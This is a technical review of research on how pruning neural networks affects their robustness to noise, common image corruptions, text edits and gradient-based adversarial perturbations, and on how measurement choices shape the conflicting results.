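# Pruning and the Robustness of Neural Networks to Input Perturbations

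## What pruning does and how robustness is measured

Pruning removes parameters from a neural network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. The parameters, mostly weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and large networks have millions or billions of them. Pruning dates from the late 1980s. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 81 papers and found that many methods shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

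Ordinary test data is clean, but in use, photographs can be blurred or dark, text can contain typing errors, and an attacker may alter an input on purpose. Robustness to input perturbations is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in these ways. Researchers disagree about how pruning affects robustness. In some experiments the pruned network keeps more accuracy than the dense model (the same network with nothing removed), and in others it keeps less. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers pruned and what they measured.

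### Removing weights

Let w be the list of all d weights in a network. Pruning multiplies w entry by entry by a mask m, a list of d zeros and ones, and the network then computes with the product m ⊙ w. For example, if the weights are 0.80, −0.03, 0.41, −0.65, 0.02 and −0.10, the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 keeps 0.80, 0.41 and −0.65 and sets the rest to zero. The pruned weights stay at zero through any further training.

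Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. He, Xie and colleagues (2022) write it in *Sparse Double Descent* as 1 − Σm/d, which gives 1 − 3/6 = 50% here. At 95% sparsity, one weight in twenty remains, which many papers call a compression ratio of 20. Blalock and colleagues found that "Pruned%" means the fraction removed in some papers and the fraction left in others, so readers should check which one a paper reports.

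Unstructured pruning removes individual weights regardless of their position. Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights, such as a filter (a small grid of weights that an image network slides across the picture), an attention head or a layer. Unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros that save storage, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from them until most of the weights are gone. Removing filters leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster right away. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that structured pruning typically gives lower accuracy than unstructured pruning at equal sparsity.

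A pruning method scores each weight and removes those with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning uses the weight's absolute value as its score, which would produce exactly the mask in the example above. Gradient-based pruning also uses the loss L, the quantity that training minimises. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so the method uses the size of this product as the score. It can therefore remove a large weight that barely affects the loss and keep a small one that affects it more.

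*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines the two scores as |w| · |∂L/∂w|^α. Setting α = 0 gives magnitude pruning, and α = 1 gives the product just described. Random pruning ignores the weights' values. It is a useful control because a benefit that also appears under random pruning cannot come from a careful choice of weights.

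A pruning method can rank scores across the whole network or only within each layer. Blalock and colleagues tested both on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. Global ranking gave higher accuracy for a given number of weights, but layer-by-layer ranking gave higher accuracy for a given theoretical speedup.

### When to prune, and how to train afterwards

The standard method has been to train the network to completion, prune it, and retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. An experimenter can remove all the intended weights at once or repeat the cycle, removing some each time. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, remove 20% of the remaining weights per round, which leaves about 11% after ten rounds (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

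Gradual pruning raises the sparsity in the course of a single training run. Shihab and colleagues use a cubic schedule that starts at step t₀ and ends at step T:

s(t) = s_final + (s_start − s_final) · (1 − (t − t₀)/(T − t₀))³

They describe the schedule as slow at first and faster later, but the formula prunes fastest at the start. Starting from zero sparsity, the network reaches seven eighths of its final sparsity by the halfway point. A third option, which drew wide interest from 2019, is to prune at initialisation, while the weights are still random.

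How the network trains after pruning matters a great deal, and much of the difference lies in the learning rate, the size of the step taken at each update. The learning rate usually falls in stages. Renda and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 182 epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate of 0.1 up to epoch 91, 0.01 up to epoch 136, and 0.001 after that. Suppose the pruned network then trains for another 120 epochs.

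- Fine-tuning keeps the final weights and trains at 0.001 throughout.
- Weight rewinding puts the surviving weights back to their values at epoch 62 and repeats the rest of the original schedule, including 29 epochs at 0.1.
- Learning-rate rewinding repeats the same schedule but starts from the final weights.

In their experiments both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning, and learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding everywhere.

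Wang and colleagues found that the learning rate used in retraining can greatly change a pruned network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-34 for 90 epochs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, pruned its filters at a 95% ratio, and retrained it for 30 epochs. The network reached 75.2% accuracy with an initial learning rate of 0.01 but only 29.9% with 0.0001. The low rate mostly left training unfinished, since that network reached 78.2% after 1,485 more epochs. When a robustness study compares a dense model with a badly retrained pruned one, the difference it measures is therefore partly due to the retraining.

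### Noise, corruptions and edited text

The simplest perturbation is random noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel. The numbers may follow a bell curve (Gaussian noise) or fall anywhere between −ε and ε. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) tested pruned networks on the second kind.

Common corruptions imitate the ways real images degrade. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. Each contains existing test images altered by 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, such as heavy JPEG compression, at five severities per type. Accuracy on these sets is an average over fixed corruptions that do not depend on the network being tested.

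A little noise can't be added to a word, so the usual robustness tests for language models edit characters or words. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, which turns "Prime Minister" into "Prime Monister", or delete a word, which turns "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" into "How much a ticket for the Titanic?" On a question-sorting task, the score of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 90.4 to 75.1 when words were deleted but only to 89.3 when words were repeated. Some of their edits, such as inserting "not", change the meaning, so the experimenter has to check that the original answer is still correct.

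Equal amounts of editing can perturb a text model's input by different amounts. Changing a single character makes the model's tokeniser split the surrounding word differently. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that this disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does.

Token dropout deletes or masks a random share of the tokens at test time. The same kind of test can be applied to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a version in which dropping 100 patches removes 51% of the image, and reports the mean of five runs because the patches are chosen at random. Token dropout differs from ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside the network during training, and from *PatchDropout* (2022), which discards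 patches during training to save computation. Networks trained with PatchDropout performed better when patches were missing at test time, so a study of token dropout needs to state whether the network was trained with missing tokens.

### The worst case within a ball

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a particular network err. The experimenter sets a budget ε and allows any change δ that keeps the input within a ball of radius ε around the original. Under the most common measure, ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's task as finding the allowed δ that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ denotes the network's parameters, x the input and y the correct label.

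Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why a chosen change does much more harm than a random one. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the chosen change moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random one if the weights are of similar size.

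Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same idea to a deep network by treating the loss as linear near the input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a simple classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of that size, but they still misclassified 86% to 90% of images perturbed by FGSM, so a network's resistance to random noise is poor evidence that it resists attacks.

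A deep network is only roughly linear, so one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and corrects course after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps rising goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and stays there. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from random points in the ball. They ran it from 100,000 such points for each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is why they treat PGD as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Any attack can miss a harmful change, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust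 than it is.

Researchers sometimes use the word "adversarial" loosely. Shihab and colleagues list adversarial attacks among their tests of a pruned language model, but the matching column of their table is headed "Token Swap". Swapping tokens is adversarial only if someone searches for the most harmful swap.

### Other meanings of noise and robustness

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". To study overfitting, He et al. gave wrong labels to 20%, 40% or 80% of their training images and tested on undamaged images. Weight faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, alter the network while the input stays intact.

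"Robustness to pruning", by contrast, means that a network keeps its performance on clean inputs as sparsity rises. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports, in a section on robustness, that the perplexity (prediction error on text, where lower is better) of the language model LLaMA-2-13B on unaltered text rises sharply beyond 60% sparsity under magnitude pruning. Liebenwein and colleagues connect this meaning with robustness to altered inputs through prune potential, the highest sparsity at which a network still matches the accuracy of the unpruned network. They measure it separately on clean and damaged images.

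### Accuracy drop and perturbed accuracy

Suppose a dense model scores 95% on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones, and its pruned version scores 92% and 69%. Real models show this pattern often enough for it to matter.

| | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy drop (clean minus perturbed) | 25 points | 23 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 73.7% | 75.0% |

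The pruned network appears more robust if a study reports the drop in accuracy or the share of accuracy kept, but less robust if it reports accuracy on perturbed images. Both calculations are correct. However, the pruned network's drop is smaller only because it lost three points on clean images, and it classifies fewer corrupted images correctly.

The drop in accuracy under perturbation helps separate sensitivity to damage from general quality, but taken alone it can make a bad classifier look robust. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything scores 10% on ten equally common classes with or without corruption, so its drop is zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar problem in real networks. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on corrupted images than the older AlexNet, but it also had a much lower clean error (23.9% against 43.5%). On their relative measure, which subtracts clean error,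 robustness had slightly declined. The clearest evidence that pruning helps is higher accuracy on perturbed inputs with clean accuracy about equal.

*Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning* (Meng, Teo and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a network as robust at an input if its prediction stays the same under attack. Because this definition includes wrong predictions that don't change, the paper's score for a pruned network counts only the inputs the network gets right both with and without the attack.

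### Fair comparisons

A pruned network has usually trained longer than its dense parent. Ten rounds of pruning, each followed by full retraining, bring the total to eleven times the original training. Extra training can change robustness by itself, so the dense model should get the same number of additional epochs on the same schedule.

Training a second dense network, with as many weights as the pruned one has left, tests whether size alone explains the result. Researchers must also choose how long to train this network. If the original dense network uses F₁ operations per image and trains for K₁ epochs, and its pruned version uses F₂ and trains for K₂, then equal computation gives the small network K₁ · (F₁/F₂) + K₂ epochs. With 90 epochs before pruning, 30 after, and half the operations, the small network trains for 210 epochs. This choice can change the outcome. At a 90% pruning ratio,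 Wang and colleagues' pruned network scored 81.6%, against 79.4% for the same small architecture trained from scratch, when total epochs were equal. With equal computation, the pruned network scored 79.7% and had no clear advantage.

Repeated runs matter most near the sparsity at which accuracy starts to collapse. Blalock and colleagues ran one method near that point with different random seeds, which set the order of the training data among other things, and got 88% accuracy from one seed and 61% from another. They also found that the ranking of methods can change with the starting network, even when a paper reports only the change in accuracy from pruning. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and compared every pruned network with its parent and with a separately trained dense network. The separate network shows how much two dense networks differ without any pruning.

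### Overfitting and regularisation

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. The usual sign is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on unseen test data. A network with 100% accuracy on the training set and 80% on the test set has a gap of 20 percentage points. Overfitting is easy to see when some training labels are wrong, which is called label noise. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the network still reaches 100% training accuracy, it has memorised the errors.

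Regularisation is anything in training that reduces overfitting. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and dropout disables random units during training. Both are explicit because the engineer adds them. Liebenwein and colleagues also discuss implicit regularisation, the tendency of ordinary training to find solutions that generalise well even when the network is large enough to memorise its data. Many researchers consider pruning a regulariser because it leaves fewer parameters for memorisation, although He and colleagues found that moderate sparsity can make overfitting worse.

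The generalisation gap is the difference in accuracy between training images and new images of the same kind, while the accuracy drop is the difference between new images and damaged versions of them. A network could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so evidence that pruning reduces overfitting does not by itself show that it improves robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that generic regularisers such as dropout gave no significant protection against adversarial examples.

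## Noisy and corrupted images

The simplest way to test how pruning affects robustness is to run a dense network and its pruned version on the same corrupted images. Researchers have done this with the standard corruption sets since 2019, with conflicting results. On ImageNet, pruned networks lost far more accuracy on noisy images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, some pruning methods also reduced accuracy on corrupted images, while others produced networks that were more accurate on them than the dense model.

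### Losses on ImageNet

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 for about 90 epochs, gradually removing the smallest weights. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each of four final sparsities (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), which let them separate the effect of pruning from variation between runs. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slowly at first, from 76.68% for the dense networks to 76.46% at 30% sparsity, 75.87% at 50% and 75.02% at 70%, and then to 72.60% at 90%.

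They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C. The training data contained no corrupted images, and the accuracies below are averages over the five severities. (Hooker and colleagues give the number of networks behind these averages as five in one place and 50 in another.)

| Test images | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Points lost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.08 |
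| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.37 |
| JPEG compression | 65.75% | 63.47% | 60.57% | 5.18 |
| Fog | 56.21% | 54.46% | 50.36% | 5.85 |
| Glass blur | 40.89% | 38.75% | 36.87% | 4.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.55 |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 13.02 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.94 |

Shot noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels to extreme values. Hooker and colleagues found that, relative to dense networks, 90%-sparse networks were 40% less accurate on images with impulse noise and 5% less accurate on clean images. (Their text attributes the 40% to shot noise, but their table lists it under impulse noise.) The relative loss was greater than 5% for every corruption they list.

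Relative measures magnify losses where the dense network already does badly, so percentage-point losses are also useful. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on clean images, by an average of 5.1 points on the nine listed corruptions other than noise, and by an average of 14.2 points on the three noise corruptions. At 70% sparsity, the losses were 1.7, 2.0 and 3.9 points. Most of the extra loss on corrupted images therefore came from pixel noise, and most of it appeared between 70% and 90% sparsity. Under glass blur, the pruned networks lost no more accuracy than on clean images.

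Another test used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers. The dense networks classified 0.89% of them correctly and the 90%-sparse networks 0.36%, a relative loss of 60%. That is a drop from about 67 images to 27, too few to conclude much about ordinary photographs. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, is a steadier measure, and it fell from 7.56% to 4.47%.

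To find which clean images pruning affects, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common predictions of dense and pruned networks for each test image. At 90% sparsity the predictions differed on 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. Even the dense networks classified only 39.8% of these images correctly, against 81.2% of the rest. Eighty-five volunteers then examined a sample without knowing which group each image came from. They judged 20% of the disputed images to have a wrong or inadequate label, against 9% of the others, and 44% to require telling apart closely related classes, again against 9%. Images with defects such as blur or overlaid text were about as common among the disputed images (13.7%) as among the others (14.4%).

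Hooker and colleagues infer from this that much of a dense network's spare capacity is used for unusual images. The survey supports this inference for rare and ambiguous images, but less strongly for damaged ones, because natural blemishes did not make pruned and dense networks disagree more often. However, these blemishes are much milder than the noise in ImageNet-C.

### How much pruning a network tolerates under noise

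Pruning within a single 90-epoch run leaves a network little time to recover. Liebenwein and colleagues gave their networks much more time by repeatedly pruning and retraining them with learning-rate rewinding. This was the best method that Renda and colleagues tested, so poor retraining does not explain the losses that followed pruning.

Their prune potential allows the pruned network a small margin δ. With E as the error rate on images of some kind D, such as foggy ones:

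P(D) = the highest sparsity at which E(pruned) − E(dense) ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.5 percentage points and saw the same trends with other margins. Suppose a dense network scores 70.0% on foggy images, and its pruned versions score 69.8% at 50% sparsity, 69.6% at 70% and 68.9% at 85%. Its prune potential for fog is then 70%, even if all three versions match the dense network on clean images.

Liebenwein and colleagues added uniform random noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured the prune potential of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They could remove about 85% of its weights on clean images. The prune potential stayed close to that value at low noise levels but fell rapidly to 0% as the noise grew, although people can still recognise the objects in the noisy images.

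They also tested common corruptions at severity level three out of five. The table shows the prune potential on clean images and its average over all corruptions.

| Network (training set) | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
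| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wide variant of ResNet, can both lose 98% of their weights with little effect on their accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, WRN16-8 can still lose almost as many, but VGG16 cannot, a difference that clean accuracy did not predict. The effect of pruning also depended on the type of corruption. As sparsity rose, ResNet-20's accuracy under JPEG compression closely followed its clean accuracy, but under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, almost none of its weights could be pruned without hurting accuracy.

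Prune potential depends on a fixed threshold for accuracy loss, so a value of 0% means only that even the lightest pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point, which is far short of collapse. Liebenwein and colleagues also compared the accuracy drops of pruned and dense networks. At the worst sparsities, ResNet-20's drop, averaged over corruptions, was about 2 points larger than the dense network's after weight pruning and about 3 points larger after filter pruning. These losses are small compared with the 14 points that ResNet-50 lost to noise on ImageNet. Filter pruning did worse than weight pruning across all the corruptions they tested.

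A pruned network also inherits much of its parent's behaviour. On test images with added noise, the pruned network's predictions matched its parent's more often than a separately trained dense network's did. This agreement weakened as sparsity rose.

Liebenwein and colleagues recovered most of the lost tolerance for pruning by including corrupted images in both the original training and the retraining. They chose nine corruptions at random for training and kept the others for testing. ResNet-20's prune potential returned to around 85%, but for some corruptions left out of training it remained much lower or varied widely between runs. They warn that noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts all appeared in both sets, so an unfamiliar kind of corruption could do more harm.

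They therefore advise engineers not to prune if inputs may change unexpectedly in deployment, to prune moderately if they can anticipate some of the changes, and to prune to the full extent only if they can account for all of them. In every case, they recommend adding altered images to the retraining data. Taken literally, the advice rules out pruning for most cameras that work outdoors. However, a half-point margin is strict, and an engineer who could accept a loss of 2 points on corrupted images would decide differently based on the same measurements.

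### Pruning methods that gained robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) challenged the view that pruning has to reduce robustness. In *A Winning Hand*, they argued that earlier studies had used unsuitable pruning methods or had started from networks with too few parameters to spare. They compared six methods on five architectures at sparsities of 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 750 pruned networks. They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C.

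Two of the methods were fine-tuning after a single round of pruning and gradual magnitude pruning during training, the method Hooker and colleagues used. Two more were weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding, which both remove 20% of the remaining weights per round. The last two, edgepopup and biprop, prune at initialisation. Edgepopup never changes the random starting weights and learns only which ones to keep. It gives each weight a score, uses the training data to adjust the scores, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. Biprop is similar but also reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

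Fine-tuning and gradual pruning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially at high sparsity, as in the earlier studies. Rewinding moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Pruning at initialisation gave larger gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy. Edgepopup also improved robustness when its random weights had full precision, so the gain does not depend on restricting the weights to two values.

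Diffenderfer and colleagues report exact figures for ResNet-18 at about 90% sparsity from a second set of runs, with three networks per setting. In these runs they also trained on images altered by AugMix, which mixes several randomly edited versions of each picture and leaves out edits that resemble the test corruptions.

| Network | Clean training: clean images | Clean training: CIFAR-10-C | AugMix training: clean images | AugMix training: CIFAR-10-C |
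|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6% | 76.1% | 96.3% | 89.8% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2% | 74.3% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| Edgepopup | 94.1% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 87.9% |
| Biprop | 93.6% | 74.6% | 93.7% | 87.1% |

Learning-rate rewinding raised accuracy on corrupted images without lowering it on clean ones, which meets the strictest test of a robustness gain. The comparison has one flaw, however, because the rewound networks were standard ResNet-18s, while the dense network and the others used a variant that arranges the operations within each block differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues chose the variant because it gave better accuracy and robustness, so the mismatch probably favoured the dense network.

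As the right-hand columns show, training with AugMix raised the dense network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 15.5 points, while the best pruning method raised it by 2.4. When AugMix was used, learning-rate rewinding's advantage over the dense network shrank to 0.6 points, and edgepopup and biprop fell below the dense network. Pruning seems to help most when nothing else in training prepares the network for corrupted images. It helped more in a network twice as wide, where learning-rate rewinding at 96% sparsity reached 91.2% with AugMix, against 89.3% for the dense version.

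Pruning also makes it practical to use several networks at once, since six networks at 95% sparsity together have 30% of the weights of one dense network. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained half of such a group with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. For each batch of 100 test images, their program compares the images' frequency content with that of the two kinds of training image and runs only the half of the group that matches better. Six of the wider networks reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, about 1.5 points more than the best single one, a gain that comes from combining networks rather than from pruning itself.

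### Which frequencies improve

CIFAR-10-C covers only some of the ways an image can change, and a pruning method could happen to do well on only those. Diffenderfer and colleagues therefore ran a more general test, based on the fact that any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, as fog and brightness do, while high-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next, as noise does.

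For an image X and a pattern U that contains a single frequency, the altered image is

X′ = X + r · ε · U

Here r is +1 or −1 at random. The pattern's strength, ε, was 3, 4 or 6. They added the pattern to each colour channel separately, measured the error rate on the altered test images, and repeated this for every frequency. The results form a heatmap with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges. Subtracting the dense network's heatmap from the pruned network's shows the frequencies at which pruning helped.

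The main heatmaps show results for Conv8, a plain convolutional network, at 80% sparsity. Pruning at initialisation reduced the error rate at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points. Rewinding brought mild to moderate improvements across much of the frequency range, and learning-rate rewinding did better than weight rewinding in a few regions. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error at more frequencies than the other methods, in some cases by 10 points.

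The next year, an overlapping group tried to find out why in *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022). They applied the same six pruning methods to Conv8, ResNet-18 and VGG16, and sorted the corruptions by the frequencies found in the difference between each corrupted image and its original. Brightness and contrast changes are low-frequency, defocus blur and pixelation are mid-frequency, and Gaussian and impulse noise are high-frequency.

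Across many networks, accuracy on altered images rises roughly linearly with accuracy on clean images, so a network above this line is more robust than its clean accuracy suggests. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that for pruned networks this relation often held for low-frequency changes and failed for pixelation and noise. Pruning at initialisation gave robustness to high-frequency corruptions in particular. In some cases the relation reversed, and networks with lower clean accuracy did better on noise.

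They then looked for network properties that could explain these differences, including the size of the Jacobian, which measures how fast the outputs change as the input pixels change. The Jacobian's size rarely predicted accuracy on altered images, even though a small Jacobian should protect against noise. The exception was networks pruned by rewinding, where a smaller Jacobian went with higher accuracy on mid-frequency corruptions.

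Fridovich-Keil and colleagues derived other candidates from a network's predictions along a path of 100 images. An image's Fourier amplitudes give the strength of each frequency, and its phases determine where the waves line up, which fixes edges and shapes. The researchers gradually moved one image's amplitudes towards those of another while keeping its phases, so that a person would still recognise the object. They recorded how soon the predicted class changed and how erratic the predictions were. They made similar measurements while changing the phases, and while blending two images pixel by pixel.

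Smoother predictions sometimes went with higher accuracy on altered images, mainly for networks pruned at initialisation. None of the measures explained most of the differences under high-frequency noise, where pruned and dense networks differ most, so the cause of the gains remains open.

### Method, dataset or training length

The choice of pruning method clearly matters, since Diffenderfer and colleagues found both losses and gains in robustness on the same data and architectures, depending on the method. But method alone cannot explain why the studies disagree, because Liebenwein and colleagues also used repeated pruning with learning-rate rewinding on CIFAR-10 and found that robustness fell.

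Network size may account for part of that disagreement. ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights and ResNet-18 about 11 million, so at 95% sparsity ResNet-18 still has twice as many weights as an unpruned ResNet-20. WRN16-8, a large network, kept almost all of its prune potential under corruption, which fits this explanation. But VGG16 is also large and lost 17 points of prune potential, so size alone does not explain the results. The measures also differ. Average accuracy over fifteen corruptions can rise even when accuracy on one of them falls by a point, but prune potential is measured separately for each corruption, so that drop counts as a failure.

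Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned VGG and ResNet classifiers after training on CIFAR-10. They removed individual weights by magnitude, filters by the sum of their absolute weights, or whole channels, then averaged accuracy over all corruptions and severities. They report in their abstract that pruning substantially improved corruption robustness, but in their list of findings they claim only that it had no negative effect. Either result conflicts with the losses that Diffenderfer and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on the same dataset. Fine-tuning can differ in learning rate and duration, which could be enough to change the outcome.

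Mitra and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Removing individual weights improved calibration substantially, and removing filters or channels improved it up to a certain degree of compression. Calibration matters for damaged images because a system can pass doubtful cases to a person only if its confidence is reliable.

The effect of pruning also depends on the dataset. Hooker and colleagues found that 90% sparsity lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points on ImageNet but by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, where they used a wide ResNet. A network that has only ten classes to separate needs fewer of its weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues ran their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their gains do not contradict the losses on ImageNet. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 on ImageNet with learning-rate rewinding,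 its prune potential fell by 22 points under corruption.

Training length varies widely between these studies. Repeated pruning with rewinding takes (n + 1)T − nr epochs, where T is the length of one full training run, n is the number of pruning rounds and r is the epoch to which the schedule rewinds. Diffenderfer and colleagues used T = 160 and r = 12 and needed 13 rounds to reach about 95% sparsity, for a total of 14 × 160 − 13 × 12 = 2,084 epochs. They trained their dense ResNet-18 for 160 epochs.

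They tested the parts of the procedure separately on ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. Pruning once, followed by extended fine-tuning, gave 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, below the dense network's 73.7%. Adding learning-rate rewinding raised this to 72.6%. Dividing the pruning into four or more rounds, with rewinding after each, gave at least 75%. They conclude that the combination of repeated pruning and rewinding produces the gain. However, each further round also adds 148 epochs of training, and they did not give a dense network the same extra time. Extra training cannot explain every gain on CIFAR-10, though, because edgepopup and biprop improved robustness without repeated rounds.

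On ImageNet, short training seems to explain part of the loss. Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, trained dense and sparse ResNet-50s for different numbers of epochs. They used AC/DC, a dynamic sparse training method that alternates five epochs with the pruning mask and five without it, so removed weights can return. The dense network reached its best clean accuracy after 88 epochs and then began to overfit. Networks at 80% and 90% sparsity needed 250 epochs, and those at 95% and 98% were still improving after 500. After 100 epochs, a 95%-sparse network had about the same training loss as a dense network after 24.

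Hooker and colleagues trained for about 90 epochs at every sparsity, which is close to the best length for a dense network but far too short for a sparse one. Their 90%-sparse networks were 4.1 points less accurate than the dense ones on clean images. With an improved recipe and 500 epochs, Kuznedelev and colleagues reduced the gap at the same sparsity to 0.3 points (78.5% against 78.8%). The pruning methods also differed, so training length may not account for all of the improvement.

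Kuznedelev and colleagues found that longer training also improved 95%-sparse networks on all 19 perturbation types in ImageNet-C (15 standard and four extra), though dense networks still did better. Some of the remaining gap may reflect lower clean accuracy, since after 1,000 epochs a 95%-sparse network reached 77.3% on clean images, against 78.8% for the dense one. Undertraining thus made the early ImageNet results worse than necessary, but correcting it did not produce the gains over dense networks seen on CIFAR-10.

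### Why importance scores can mislead

Some of the harm may come from the way pruning methods decide which weights matter. Many of their scores rest on the same approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Changing the weights by a small amount δ changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

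For the removal of a single weight wᵢ, this adds a curvature term to the estimate behind gradient-based pruning:

ΔLᵢ ≈ −gᵢwᵢ + ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so only the second term remains. Optimal brain damage, a pruning method from 1990, uses that term as its score. If the curvature Hᵢᵢ is the same for every weight, this score ranks weights by absolute value, as magnitude pruning does.

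The gradient and curvature here are computed on clean training images. On corrupted images, the loss is a different function of the weights, with its own gradient and curvature. The network was not trained on that loss and is unlikely to be at its minimum, so the first term no longer vanishes.

Suppose two weights of 0.1 and 0.2 each have a curvature of 1. On clean images, removing the smaller one raises the loss by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 and removing the larger one raises it by 0.02, so the method removes the smaller. If the gradient on noisy images is −0.5 for the smaller weight and zero for the larger, with the same curvature, removing the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055, nearly three times as much as removing the larger one. The method therefore removes the wrong weight for noisy images, an error that cannot be detected from the clean data.

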